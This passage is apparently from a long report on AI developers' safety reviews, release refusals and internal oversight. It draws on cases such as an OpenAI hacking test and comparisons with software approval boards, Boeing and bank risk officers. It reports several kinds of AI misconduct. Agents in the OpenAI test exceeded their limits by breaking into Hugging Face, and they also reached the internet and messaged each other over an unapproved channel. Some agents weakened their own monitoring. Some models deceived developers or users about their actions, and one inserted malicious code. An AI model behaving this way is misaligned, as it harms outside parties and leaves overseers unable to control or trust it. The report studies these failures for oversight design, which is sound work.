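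Around 26 May, an internal team saw an AI agent exchanging messages with other agents through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to. This was more than six weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test and also found the message channel. The on-call responders advised that the test did not need to be stopped, and it continued.

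On 5 July, after heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service, a second alert led to a proper security response. Responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, removed exposed credentials and closed the routes they knew about. But the response leaders did not know about the message channel or understand why communication between agents mattered, and they treated the problem as a security flaw in one piece of software. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 11 July agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

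OpenAI then learned of the attack when Hugging Face publicly announced on 16 July that it had suffered a break-in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried that its own data was affected. A new internal alert on 19 July led investigators to connect the two events on the 20th, and OpenAI told the public on the 21st. Staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving the model family concerned, but six days later they found one more version still running.

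Each group knew only part of what was happening. The team in May knew about the messages and the internet access. The responders in June knew the messages were connected to movement through the network. The leaders in July knew the agents had taken over an important service, and had the authority to halt the tests. If the leaders had also known what the other two groups knew, they would have had much stronger grounds for keeping the tests switched off until somebody understood what the agents were doing.

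Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that engineers evaded safety checks, concealed the warnings, resented the safety staff or feared that reporting a problem would hold up their work. But the account is the company's own, and it doesn't explain why the warning in May went no further. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early signs contributed to the incident, and says it is still reviewing the process. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

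The decision on 27 June was harder to get right than it looks in hindsight. The test was meant to find out whether models could break into computer systems, so an alert about models probing a network might have looked like normal test activity. Because real trouble and normal operation produced similar alerts, false alarms were unusually hard to distinguish from real ones. OpenAI also had not applied its best tool to these tests: automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. A later trial on the records showed that the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

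OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, somebody needed a reason to stop the test. If staff had rated the June alert as severe, the new rule would have required a pause, because their investigation had confirmed that the activity was real.

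The rule depends on people following it quickly. On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI announced the rule, an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot, and stopping it took two and a half hours. The rule may not have applied in this case, because it covers only the most severe alerts.

The incident led OpenAI to pause some of its training for weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena. A manager who thinks safety staff cause delays might compare these consequences with the delay from stopping one test on a Saturday in June.

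In October 2026, OpenAI also reported that some of its AI agents had weakened the monitoring they were under, so a check can now fail even if no employee decides to avoid it.

### Keeping a model inside the company

OpenAI was never going to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and only a small number of its staff used the model, so a check on public releases would not have covered it. This gap in coverage may be growing, because the models that companies use only internally are becoming more capable than the ones they sell.

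Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Her Axios article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, most of them unnamed. They described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. One response under discussion was to stop releasing new frontier models to the public and deploy them only internally. Some people wanted to stop training new models altogether.

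Restricting a model to staff guards against some dangers, such as criminals asking it for help with an attack. But internal use can increase the danger that these employees described, which is that the model itself acts in ways nobody intended. Staff may even give it access to the computers on which the company trains its next model, and fewer people see its mistakes. There is also no launch date, which would normally force the company to finish its tests and publish the results.

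When reviewers block a model's release, they can move a risk instead of removing it. Suppose they decide that a model is too dangerous to sell, and the company complies but lets 3,000 of its own engineers use it to write software. Everybody has followed the rules, and the safety team can record a success, but the model is now working inside the organisation where a loss of control might do the most damage.

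Anthropic's spokesperson made much the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but the employees' concern went beyond releases.

Heavy internal use of unreleased models is already normal. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased system that it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used it "heavily" for coding and other work, and found it noticeably better for many tasks. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release. Anthropic wasn't dodging review, because it covered Model 2 in the same risk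 report that raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". But the case shows how much work a model can do for a company without being released.

Mills says companies might also keep their best models internal and sell products made with them, for example in science or business software. Those products would affect the public even though the model itself was never released. A review that begins when a company offers customers access to a new model could miss such a model completely.

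Governments can create the same gap. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticises a government plan for testing frontier models before release. Companies would reportedly be "encouraged" to wait until a model was "as close to public release as possible" before handing it over, and their own employees could not use it after that. A company that relied on a new model for its daily work would have a strong reason to hand it over late, so the model might be used internally for months before the government tested it.

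Using a model internally without a release review is a workaround only if the motive is to avoid the reviewers. A team that loses an argument about release and then quietly connects the model to more internal systems is going around its reviewers. A company that never planned a release isn't doing that, but its reviewers see just as little. The motive makes no difference to whether reviewers catch a dangerous model, and the remedy in both cases is a check at the start of internal use.

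### Who goes around a release check

None of these accounts describes an engineer releasing a model without the reviewers' knowledge. Two involve claims by OpenAI's chief executive. Two others involve decisions by Microsoft. A product team could have set up the Indian test, but the wider launch of Bing's chatbot was clearly a decision for senior managers. ChatGPT and GPT-5.5 were company launches. The staff in the Hugging Face case misjudged or failed to pass on what they saw, but they weren't trying to avoid scrutiny.

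The cases also give little support to the idea that refusals provoke evasion. In both Microsoft cases, someone had objected beforehand but did not have the final say. In the other cases, there is no sign that reviewers had refused anything. Altman's alleged claim about the lawyers would have avoided a review that had not yet begun. Nobody has said under oath that he wanted to avoid it because past reviews had been slow or hostile.

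This count overrepresents executives because lawyers question chief executives and reporters write about them. No court would hear about an engineer who connected an internal model to one more database, or who described an update as minor to avoid a form. Most of the workarounds in the Dutch hospitals would have remained unknown if nobody had been on the ward to observe them. Outsiders can't tell whether AI developers also have many small workarounds.

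For the release of a flagship model, though, the pattern is probably real. To launch a frontier model, a company has to set aside a large amount of computing power, prepare prices and contracts, brief its partners and announce the product. An engineer can't do all this alone. Hundreds of people know about the launch, so an executive can't keep it secret, and the safety team will hear of it by the public announcement at the latest.

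The state of a safety review can stay secret even when the launch is visible. Everyone at OpenAI could see that GPT-4 was getting new features, but few people knew how many of them the safety panel had approved. A launch therefore involves concealment from people higher up than in the studies of office workers, where employees hid their workarounds from the security department, often with a manager's quiet consent. In OpenAI's cases, the board did not know, and some ordinary employees were better informed than its members, including the person who told McCauley about India.

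Executives also need workarounds less than office workers do, because they can often overrule a reviewer openly. If Altman already had the final say on releases in 2022 and 2023, as OpenAI's later rules provide, it is odd that he would claim an approval or an exemption that did not exist. The most likely explanation is that an open override would have caused him trouble. Murati might have objected, or the board might have asked why. That would suggest the release checks had some influence.

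The comparison with shadow IT works better for the small decisions around a launch, such as which tests to repeat after an update or whether to let an experiment run over a weekend. One or two people can make these decisions and leave little trace, but they can matter a great deal. For example, the on-call staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June didn't need an executive's approval.

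## What helping product teams gains and what it costs

The practical argument for helping product teams is that a safety team can't approve every small decision around a launch, so it needs engineers to make many of them well on their own. Reviewers can help by advising teams early in a product's design, building tools with safe default settings, training a developer in each team as their contact, or agreeing with the team beforehand how much failure will pause its releases. Software companies have done all of this for years, mostly to prevent outages and security breaches, so most of the evidence comes from them.

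### Whether outside approval prevents failures

The best-known evidence against gatekeepers is *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a report by DORA, a research group at Google. DORA surveyed people who build and run software about how their organisations approve changes. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee from outside the team) had to approve every significant change, and DORA found no evidence that their changes failed less often. Respondents with a clear approval process, who knew the steps and trusted that an answer would come in time, were 1.8 times more likely to be among the best performers.

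DORA's explanation is that approvals delay releases, which makes them bigger. A team that waits two weeks for approval saves up two weeks of changes and releases them together. If something breaks, the damage is greater and the cause is harder to find. DORA reports that its data supported this explanation. It recommends that a teammate review each change while automated tests check it for faults.

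The figure of 2.6 overstates the case against approval boards, because the link between outside approval and low performance is partly true by definition. DORA sorted respondents into performance groups by how often they released software, how long a change took to go live, how quickly they recovered from failures and what share of changes failed. Any approval that takes time lengthens the wait for a change to go live, and usually makes releases less frequent too. The share of changes that fail matters more for safety, and DORA found no evidence that outside approval lowers it, but didn't show that approval raises it either.

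The survey is also weak evidence that boards are useless. Respondents reported both their approval process and their results, at a single point in time. DORA reached them through mailing lists, social media and one another, so many probably worked at organisations that already favoured fast, frequent releases. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after bad releases. If so, the strictest boards will tend to oversee the most fragile software, and a board could prevent many failures and still have an average number of them. DORA's summary of its earlier research doesn't settle the question. In one sentence DORA describes heavyweight approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means fewer failures, but in another it reports no such benefit. Both sentences cite the same 2014 report.

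Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined board decisions at financial firms. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes that the regulator reviewed from 2019, and at some firms the board had rejected none, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Yet major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident, and failed changes accounted for a quarter of all high-severity incidents, according to the FCA. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that the regulator suspected boards were doing more "flight control" than assurance, which presumably means they kept changes from colliding but did little to check whether each one was sound.

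A board with a high approval rate can still be useful, because teams may repair or drop weak proposals before it sees them. But a board that has never refused a proposal hasn't shown that it can. It may delay teams without keeping out weak proposals, which is about the worst combination, since delay is the best-supported cause of evasion.

Boards might do better by reviewing fewer changes. In the survey behind *The New Change Management*, by the analyst firm Forrester, effective change management had some of the strongest correlations with reliable service, but sending every change to a board did not correlate with reliability or failure rates. Forrester concludes that organisations waste heavy procedures on low-risk changes. Reviewing fewer changes requires someone to decide which are low-risk, and a team in a hurry has a reason to classify its own changes that way.

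How far this applies to a frontier model depends on whether the developer can undo a mistake. Suppose a routine change has a 5% chance of failing, and a failure takes an hour to notice and reverse. The expected disruption is three minutes, which doesn't justify a week's delay. A developer can also quickly withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't take back instructions the model has already given to somebody planning an attack. If it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't withdraw the model at all.

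Routine failures also produce error messages and complaints, whereas someone who gets dangerous help from a model has no reason to complain. A developer can widen access to a new model in stages, but it can't split the model itself into fifty small changes. DORA's findings therefore apply better to the prompts, filters and minor updates around a model than to its first release. DORA also leaves boards a role in decisions that weigh time to market against business risk, and releasing a frontier model is such a decision.

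### Early advice

Reviewers who join a project at the design stage spend hours on products that may never launch. In return, they hear about projects sooner, and their suggestions take less work to adopt because nobody has to rebuild anything. DORA's *State of DevOps 2018* (2018) links high performance to several practices, including bringing security into development earlier. In *S3C2 Summit 2023-11* (2024), which reports on an industry meeting about software security, participants said that companies win developers' support by involving them in writing the security strategy. They also wanted executives to back the work, so they didn't expect cooperation to succeed on goodwill alone.

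For *It's Scary…It's Confusing…It's Dull*, Haney and Lutters (2018) interviewed 28 security advocates, professionals whose job includes persuading others to adopt safer practices. The advocates said they had to earn trust before anyone would listen. They tried to be honest about risks without leaving people feeling helpless, gave practical recommendations and promoted security products that people could use. They needed technical knowledge as well as friendliness. In a later talk of the same title about these interviews, Haney (2019) quotes one advocate who insisted on understanding the technology because "you don't just guess your way out of it".

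Most participants had more than ten years in security and described what they believed worked. The study didn't include the people they were trying to persuade, who might have remembered the advice differently or not at all. Nahar and colleagues watched both sides and found that data scientists ignored a governance team offering much the same kind of help.

Early advice goes wrong when people mistake it for a review. For example, a safety engineer might comment on a design in March, and the team might change it in May. By the July launch, everybody remembers that safety was consulted, although the engineer commented only on the earlier design. Some abilities of frontier models also become apparent only after training, so advice at the design stage cannot replace a test of the finished model.

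### Tools with the safe choice built in

A safety team can also build its advice into software, such as a template for connecting a model to company data that records every request and gives the model read-only access to files. An engineer who wants something riskier has to switch those settings off, so the safer choice is also the quicker one. The safety team needs engineering time to build the template and keep it working as the systems around it change.

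Some tools can block a change without making anyone wait. DORA gives the example of an automated limit that stops developers from making a change that would raise computing or storage costs too much, even if a colleague has approved it. An AI company could set a similar limit on the permissions a team gives to a model. The company would still refuse some requests, but within seconds and under the same rule for everyone.

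Tools can also help their makers gain influence. In *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. They describe specialists inside a company as competing for the attention of decision makers who have plenty of other information. Personal connections help, but they also treat "toolmaking" as central, by which they mean adopting, using and reshaping tools. For example, if a bank's directors use a risk manager's model whenever they discuss a large loan, her judgement about which risks matter is part of the discussion even when she isn't in the room.

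A tool probably gives its makers influence only if it helps people with a decision they already have to make. This would help to explain why ready-made material sometimes fails, as the templates did in the organisation that Nahar and colleagues studied. A test that shows a product manager which of two versions leaks customers' data might help with such a decision, but a safety questionnaire whose score is just filed away doesn't.

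Safety teams can gain influence without making products safer, though. The bank study was about how risk managers got executives to listen, and executives may well prefer a tool that makes their plans look manageable. A standard tool also protects only against dangers its makers thought of. Teams with unusual projects are the most likely to find that the template doesn't fit, and they may then build their own connections to the data with no protection.

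Another drawback is that better safety help can lead an AI developer to take on more dangerous work. Kaplan and Mikes, in *Risk Management*, present this effect as a benefit, arguing that good risk management adds value by letting firms take on riskier projects and strategies. That is a reasonable aim for a bank with enough capital, but at an AI developer it can increase the danger. If reviewers halve the risk of each project and the company responds by taking on three times as many, the total risk rises by half.

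### Security champions

A security champion is a developer who acts as the security team's contact inside a product team, usually alongside her ordinary work. The company gives up some of her programming time and has to train her. In return, her colleagues can ask her questions directly instead of waiting for the security team, and she can alert the security team to late changes before they go live.

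Appointing champions doesn't guarantee much by itself. In *Security Champions Without Support*, Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues (2023) tracked what happened when a large e-commerce company appointed champions in five development teams. They scored each team's security practices against a standard model and held 15 interviews with champions and other developers. The teams differed widely in how many secure practices they adopted, and the champions differed in knowledge and commitment. But the champions agreed that they got too little support from the company's security experts and from management.

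That is a plausible way for the idea to fail. A company can quickly appoint a champion and feel that it has dealt with security, even though the champion's deadlines haven't changed. But with only five teams, the study can't show how much of the difference between them was due to their champions.

*Facilitating Security Champions in software projects* describes a larger programme, drawing on a survey of 73 champions at a big Norwegian software company and interviews with 11 people. Volunteers and people assigned to the role had different motives and different ideas of what the job involved. The company also had trouble introducing champions to the role, training them and communicating with them. An AI developer that relied on volunteers would presumably get keener champions, but in the teams that already cared about safety. Ali and colleagues found the same bias among ethics staff.

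The most impressive numbers come from an industry benchmark, the Building Security In Maturity Model, which scores firms on the security practices they have adopted, including running a champions programme. In its fifteenth edition, 90% of the highest-scoring fifth of firms had a champions programme, compared with 32% of the lowest-scoring fifth, according to Information Security Buzz. *BSIMM trends and recommendations*, from the benchmark's publisher, Synopsys, reports that firms with a programme scored 25% higher on average in the previous edition. Synopsys describes this as the programme's measurable impact, but having a programme itself adds to the score, and a firm with a large security budget will tend to have champions and most of the other practices as well. The figures don't measure whether firms with champions suffer fewer break-ins.

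A safety champion on a product team could greatly extend a release check's coverage, because she sees small decisions that never reach a reviewer. She is also well placed to answer colleagues' questions about safe settings. She is less well placed to stop a release, because her pay and promotion depend on a manager who wants the launch.

### Error budgets

An error budget is an agreed amount of failure, after which a team stops releasing new features and works on reliability. Google developed the idea for its online services. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, sets out how it works for an imaginary mobile game. The service has a reliability target, for instance that 99.9% of requests succeed. The budget is whatever the target leaves over:

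error budget = 1 − target = 1 − 0.999 = 0.1%

If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, it can fail 1,000 of them. While the service stays within that budget, the team can release changes under its normal procedures. Once it goes over, the team stops all changes except security fixes and highest-priority repairs until the service is back on target. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, or 200 failed requests in this example, the team must investigate and make at least one urgent repair. If people disagree about the calculation or what should follow from it, the chief technology officer decides.

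Error budgets are attractive because nobody has to argue about each release. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) says that without one, developers push for speed while operations staff protect stability by rejecting changes, and each side obstructs the other. Under an error budget, they manage the allowance together. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* goes further, saying that error budgets "eliminate the structural tension" between the two.

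Helping product teams can still end in refusing a release. Google Cloud describes a policy in which reliability engineers first receive automatic alerts, then ask the developers for help, and finally block releases if the error budget runs out and nobody has found the cause. But the developers agreed to this rule when they had no particular launch to defend, and they can see the budget running down, so they can predict a refusal and have time to do something about it.

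Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, warn against resetting an error budget at the start of each calendar month, because a team that overspends on the first day would face a month without releases, while one that overspends on the 28th might hardly notice. They prefer to count the previous 30 days.

A freeze can also cause problems later, because if developers keep writing features during it, the changes accumulate and reach users all at once. Google has seen this after its freezes around Black Friday and New Year, and it expects an unusual number of failures in the following week. This is the same problem with large batches that DORA describes, but here it results from a rule the developers had accepted.

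For launches that the business insists on, Hilton and colleagues suggest a "silver bullet", a strictly limited right for product managers to override the freeze. To discourage its use, they want the company to treat each override as a failure and investigate how it came about. An override that is recorded and has consequences is much better than one agreed informally, and AI developers could copy this rule almost unchanged.

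Error budgets work only if people believe in the reliability target. Google's *Implementing SLOs* says everyone involved must approve the target and the organisation must commit to using the budget in its decisions, or the target will be "without teeth". In McCoy and Forsgren's survey, nearly 54% of respondents had no such targets. The evidence for error budgets is mostly Google's own experience and a few case studies, with no comparison of similar teams that did and didn't use them.

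The method doesn't work for catastrophic risks, because it requires failures that are frequent enough to count and mild enough to tolerate. No developer could agree on an acceptable monthly number of assisted bioweapon attacks. Counting wouldn't help much either, because a developer that had released 30 models without a disaster could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a disaster rate above roughly one per ten models.

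A developer could still set a budget for lapses in the process. For example, if a product area submitted three models late in one quarter, its next launch would wait until someone had fixed the cause. Late submissions are easy to count, and a company can survive each one. Teams would have a reason to disguise them, so someone outside the product area would have to count them. Thurgood's policy already accounts for misclassified errors that should have used up the budget but didn't.

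### Reviewers who stop reporting

All four practices bring reviewers closer to the people they check, which can damage a review in two ways. Reviewers may stop seeing a danger, perhaps because they helped design the safeguard and think it works. Or they may see the danger and not report it, because they want the product to succeed or will need the team's goodwill later. One advocate quoted by Haney said that people would "freak out" if they knew everything the advocate knew, and preferred to tell a smaller group who could "quietly fix it". That is sensible while attackers can still exploit a flaw, but it would be a bad habit in someone whose job is to tell executives why a model shouldn't be released.

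Boeing is the best-documented case of knowledge failing to reach the people who needed it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work. At Boeing, these employees, called authorised representatives, checked on the FAA's behalf whether designs met its safety rules. They were experts who were involved early and stayed close to the work, as advice to safety teams recommends.

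Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A flight-control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty readings from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the aircraft in September 2020. It found that authorised representatives had, in several instances, failed to give the FAA important information. In some, a representative raised a concern inside Boeing, but the company didn't change the design adequately and the FAA never heard about it. These concerns included repeated activation of MCAS and the effect of faulty sensor data, both central to the crashes.

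Some of the representatives recognised the danger and told their employer, but not the regulator they were supposed to represent. Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives suggests one reason, since 39% said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The Boeing case is better evidence about reviewers who depend on the company than about reviewers who are friendly with product teams. Boeing paid the FAA's representatives and controlled their careers, so they had reason to keep quiet even if they disliked the project's managers. Staff reviewers at an AI developer are in much the same position however friendly they are with product teams, and a security champion is in a worse one because her manager runs the project. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more say over who could act as a representative and banned interference with representatives'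 work. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its representatives had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly over pay.

Bank supervision shows that reviewers can become deferential even to organizations that don't pay them. In 2009, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. The New York Fed's examiners worked for a public institution with considerable legal powers, and many of them dealt with the same large bank day after day.

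Beim reported that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks and had therefore been less forceful in looking for problems and following them up. One person he interviewed had seen this "capture" set in within three weeks of starting the job. Examiners need bankers to explain their business, and bankers are likely to explain less to an examiner who has just embarrassed them. This gives examiners a reason to soften findings even if they aren't corrupt and don't like the bankers.

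But Beim also found a problem within the New York Fed itself. Staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and some waited to learn what the boss thought before giving an opinion. Moving examiners between banks every year wouldn't have fixed that. Beim relied mainly on interviews with people looking back on a disaster, and he had no group of more distant supervisors to compare them with, so he couldn't determine how much each problem contributed.

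In 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* brought the report's findings about the New York Fed to a wider public, along with secret recordings made by Carmen Segarra, a former examiner there. She said the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed denied this, and a court had already dismissed her lawsuit.

### What distance costs

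People who defend close working relationships have a good reply, based partly on the Boeing case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The US transport department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in 2021. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, and important FAA engineers didn't know that the company had later made it much more powerful.

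The FAA's own staff weren't paid by Boeing, but they couldn't object to a danger they didn't understand. Keeping them further from Boeing would have made this worse. It would also have been impractical, because Boeing had roughly 1,500 representatives and the FAA had far too few staff to replace them. A committee advising the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and should continue.

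Formal independence didn't guarantee that the FAA would be firm with Boeing either. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. An agency can keep its engineers independent of a manufacturer while its senior managers are close to the manufacturer's executives.

Some people at Boeing understood the risk but didn't tell the FAA, which had the power to act but didn't understand the danger. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the people who understood the risk also weren't the ones with the power to act, though there was no sign of pressure to keep quiet. Neither case would have gone better if the people who understood the risk had been less involved.

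The health physicists Huising studied were both close to the laboratories and strict with them, and they worked for a safety office that didn't depend on any one laboratory's results. That suggests a developer should worry less about how much time reviewers spend with a product team and more about who sets the reviewers' pay, who reads their reports and whether they share in the credit for a launch.

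A developer could also have one safety engineer help a team build its safeguards and another, who had no part in building them, decide whether they are good enough. This takes two specialists where one might have done, and there aren't many. It also fails if the second engineer knows only what the team chooses to show her. The first engineer would have to pass on what she has learned, including the embarrassing parts, and a team that expects this may tell her less. Outside assessors face a similar problem.

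Companies can fairly easily ask reviewers whether they feel pressured. In Boeing's survey, about two years before the first crash, more than a third of respondents reported pressure. An AI developer could ask its reviewers and security champions the same questions in an anonymous survey every few months. The answers would have to go to someone other than the managers whose launches the respondents review.

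## What makes a refusal hold

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Other developers have delayed or restricted models, but Zeff (2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping one altogether in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story. Most objections at AI developers so far had failed, so the case raises the question of why some succeed.

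### The model OpenAI held back

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. But it wrote better and finished more difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

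The reviewers therefore had the model before launch, their tests found a problem, and the company held the release. It is much harder to tell why the company held it.

OpenAI had good reasons to launch. Sam Altman was giving the main speech at its annual developer conference the next day. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that losing a model just before the event would hurt, and that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic.

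It also had good reasons not to. Announcing a model that was worse at staying within its instructions would have been awkward that week. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases entering government websites without authorisation. Its president, Greg Brockman, was also due at a White House event on the day of the conference, at a time when technology companies were under pressure to answer for how people could abuse their models.

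OpenAI also gave up less by holding the model back than the headlines suggested. It told the press that it would keep the underlying base model and build later versions of GPT-6 on it. Customers could still use the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Reviewers ask for far less when they object to a single version than when they object to anything built on the model.

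The comparison with the predecessor probably helped too. People can argue at length about how much deception is acceptable in a model, but it is harder to defend one that deceives users more than the version already on sale.

But such a comparison doesn't always stop a release. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Jackson, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. OpenAI had already released the model on 3 September, so the finding came too late to stop the release.

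None of these accounts describes how OpenAI reached its decision about GPT-6.1, including whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended holding the model, who had the final word, or whether a product manager argued for launching. If Altman wanted to launch and Jain's team changed his mind, that would be strong evidence that the team had influence. But the announcement would have looked the same if Altman had already decided that a launch was too risky that week and the test results gave him a good reason.

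Outsiders also don't know when OpenAI would have told them, because it confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. If companies drop other models without announcing it, the public record will understate how often reviewers succeed.

Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and thinks it was the right one, but objects to a private company making it at all. The decision seems unlikely to have been a stunt to excite investors, since there were signs that they were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, but Jackson expects some people to dismiss it as one.

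### A slowdown in August and a restricted model in April

OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

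OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026. By then, it had also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Engineers still had to move many Astra workloads to more secure systems, and safety research had priority. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research".

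Of the recent cases, this one best supports the idea that a written rule can hold up work. OpenAI had published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, long before it had a model that could reach the Critical threshold for hacking. When the first results came in, the people who wanted to stop did not have to prove that Astra was dangerous, because nobody could show it was below the threshold. A rule like that puts a reviewer with incomplete evidence in a much stronger position than one that requires her to prove harm.

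OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the Astra results and the Hugging Face incident in July, so the rule wasn't the only cause. In Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, a source said the incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about developing more capable models safely. After the incident, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down or suspend their models, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

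OpenAI's own researchers may have added to the pressure. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of them would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems. If Freedman is right, researchers have power that isn't written into any framework, because a developer that loses enough of them can't easily replace them. But the threat of leaving works best before people resign, because afterwards the company has fewer people inside to object.

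OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its main rival. Days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report, and both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings. So one company can slow down alone despite competition, at least for a few weeks.

The refusal to release Astra lasted only about a few weeks. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the launch came with much stronger protections against harmful hacking. Giving engineers time to build safeguards is a good use of a refusal, but what the AI Security Institute reported later that month raises doubts about whether they had enough.

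The slowdown left behind at least one new check. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff could use it more widely. This extends oversight to internal use, where companies' rules have mostly been looser. But OpenAI still designs the evaluation and decides what counts as a pass. It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework that had triggered the slowdown, and a company can make the next refusal harder to justify by changing its rules.

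Anthropic's decision in April is harder to attribute to an incident, since it came three months before the Hugging Face break-in. Because of a leap in hacking ability, the company gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in finding them.

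By then Anthropic was no longer bound by a fixed promise to pause, because it had loosened that language in February. Its policy leaves such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the most natural explanation is that they chose to refuse, presumably relying on staff's test results. The refusal also came with an alternative, since Anthropic could still show what the model could do and let large organisations use it. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

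No account of these cases describes reviewers stopping an executive who wanted to go ahead. It may still have happened, since companies have little reason to publicise such arguments. But three cases at two companies, each with several possible causes, are too few to isolate the effect of a safety team's authority. Banks are more useful because there are many of them and they differ in how much power they give the people who monitor risk.

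### How much power a bank gives its risk officer

A bank's chief risk officer has a job much like a safety lead's. She has to tell colleagues that a profitable deal could go badly wrong, often years before anyone can see whether she was right. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) asked in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* whether American banks lost less when they gave this officer more standing.

Ellul and Yerramilli built an index from six facts about each bank. Four are whether the bank has a risk officer, whether she is an executive officer, whether she is among the five best-paid executives, and how her pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether an independent member of the board's risk committee has banking experience and how often the committee meets. They combined the six using principal component analysis, a method that gives more weight to items that tend to vary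 together.

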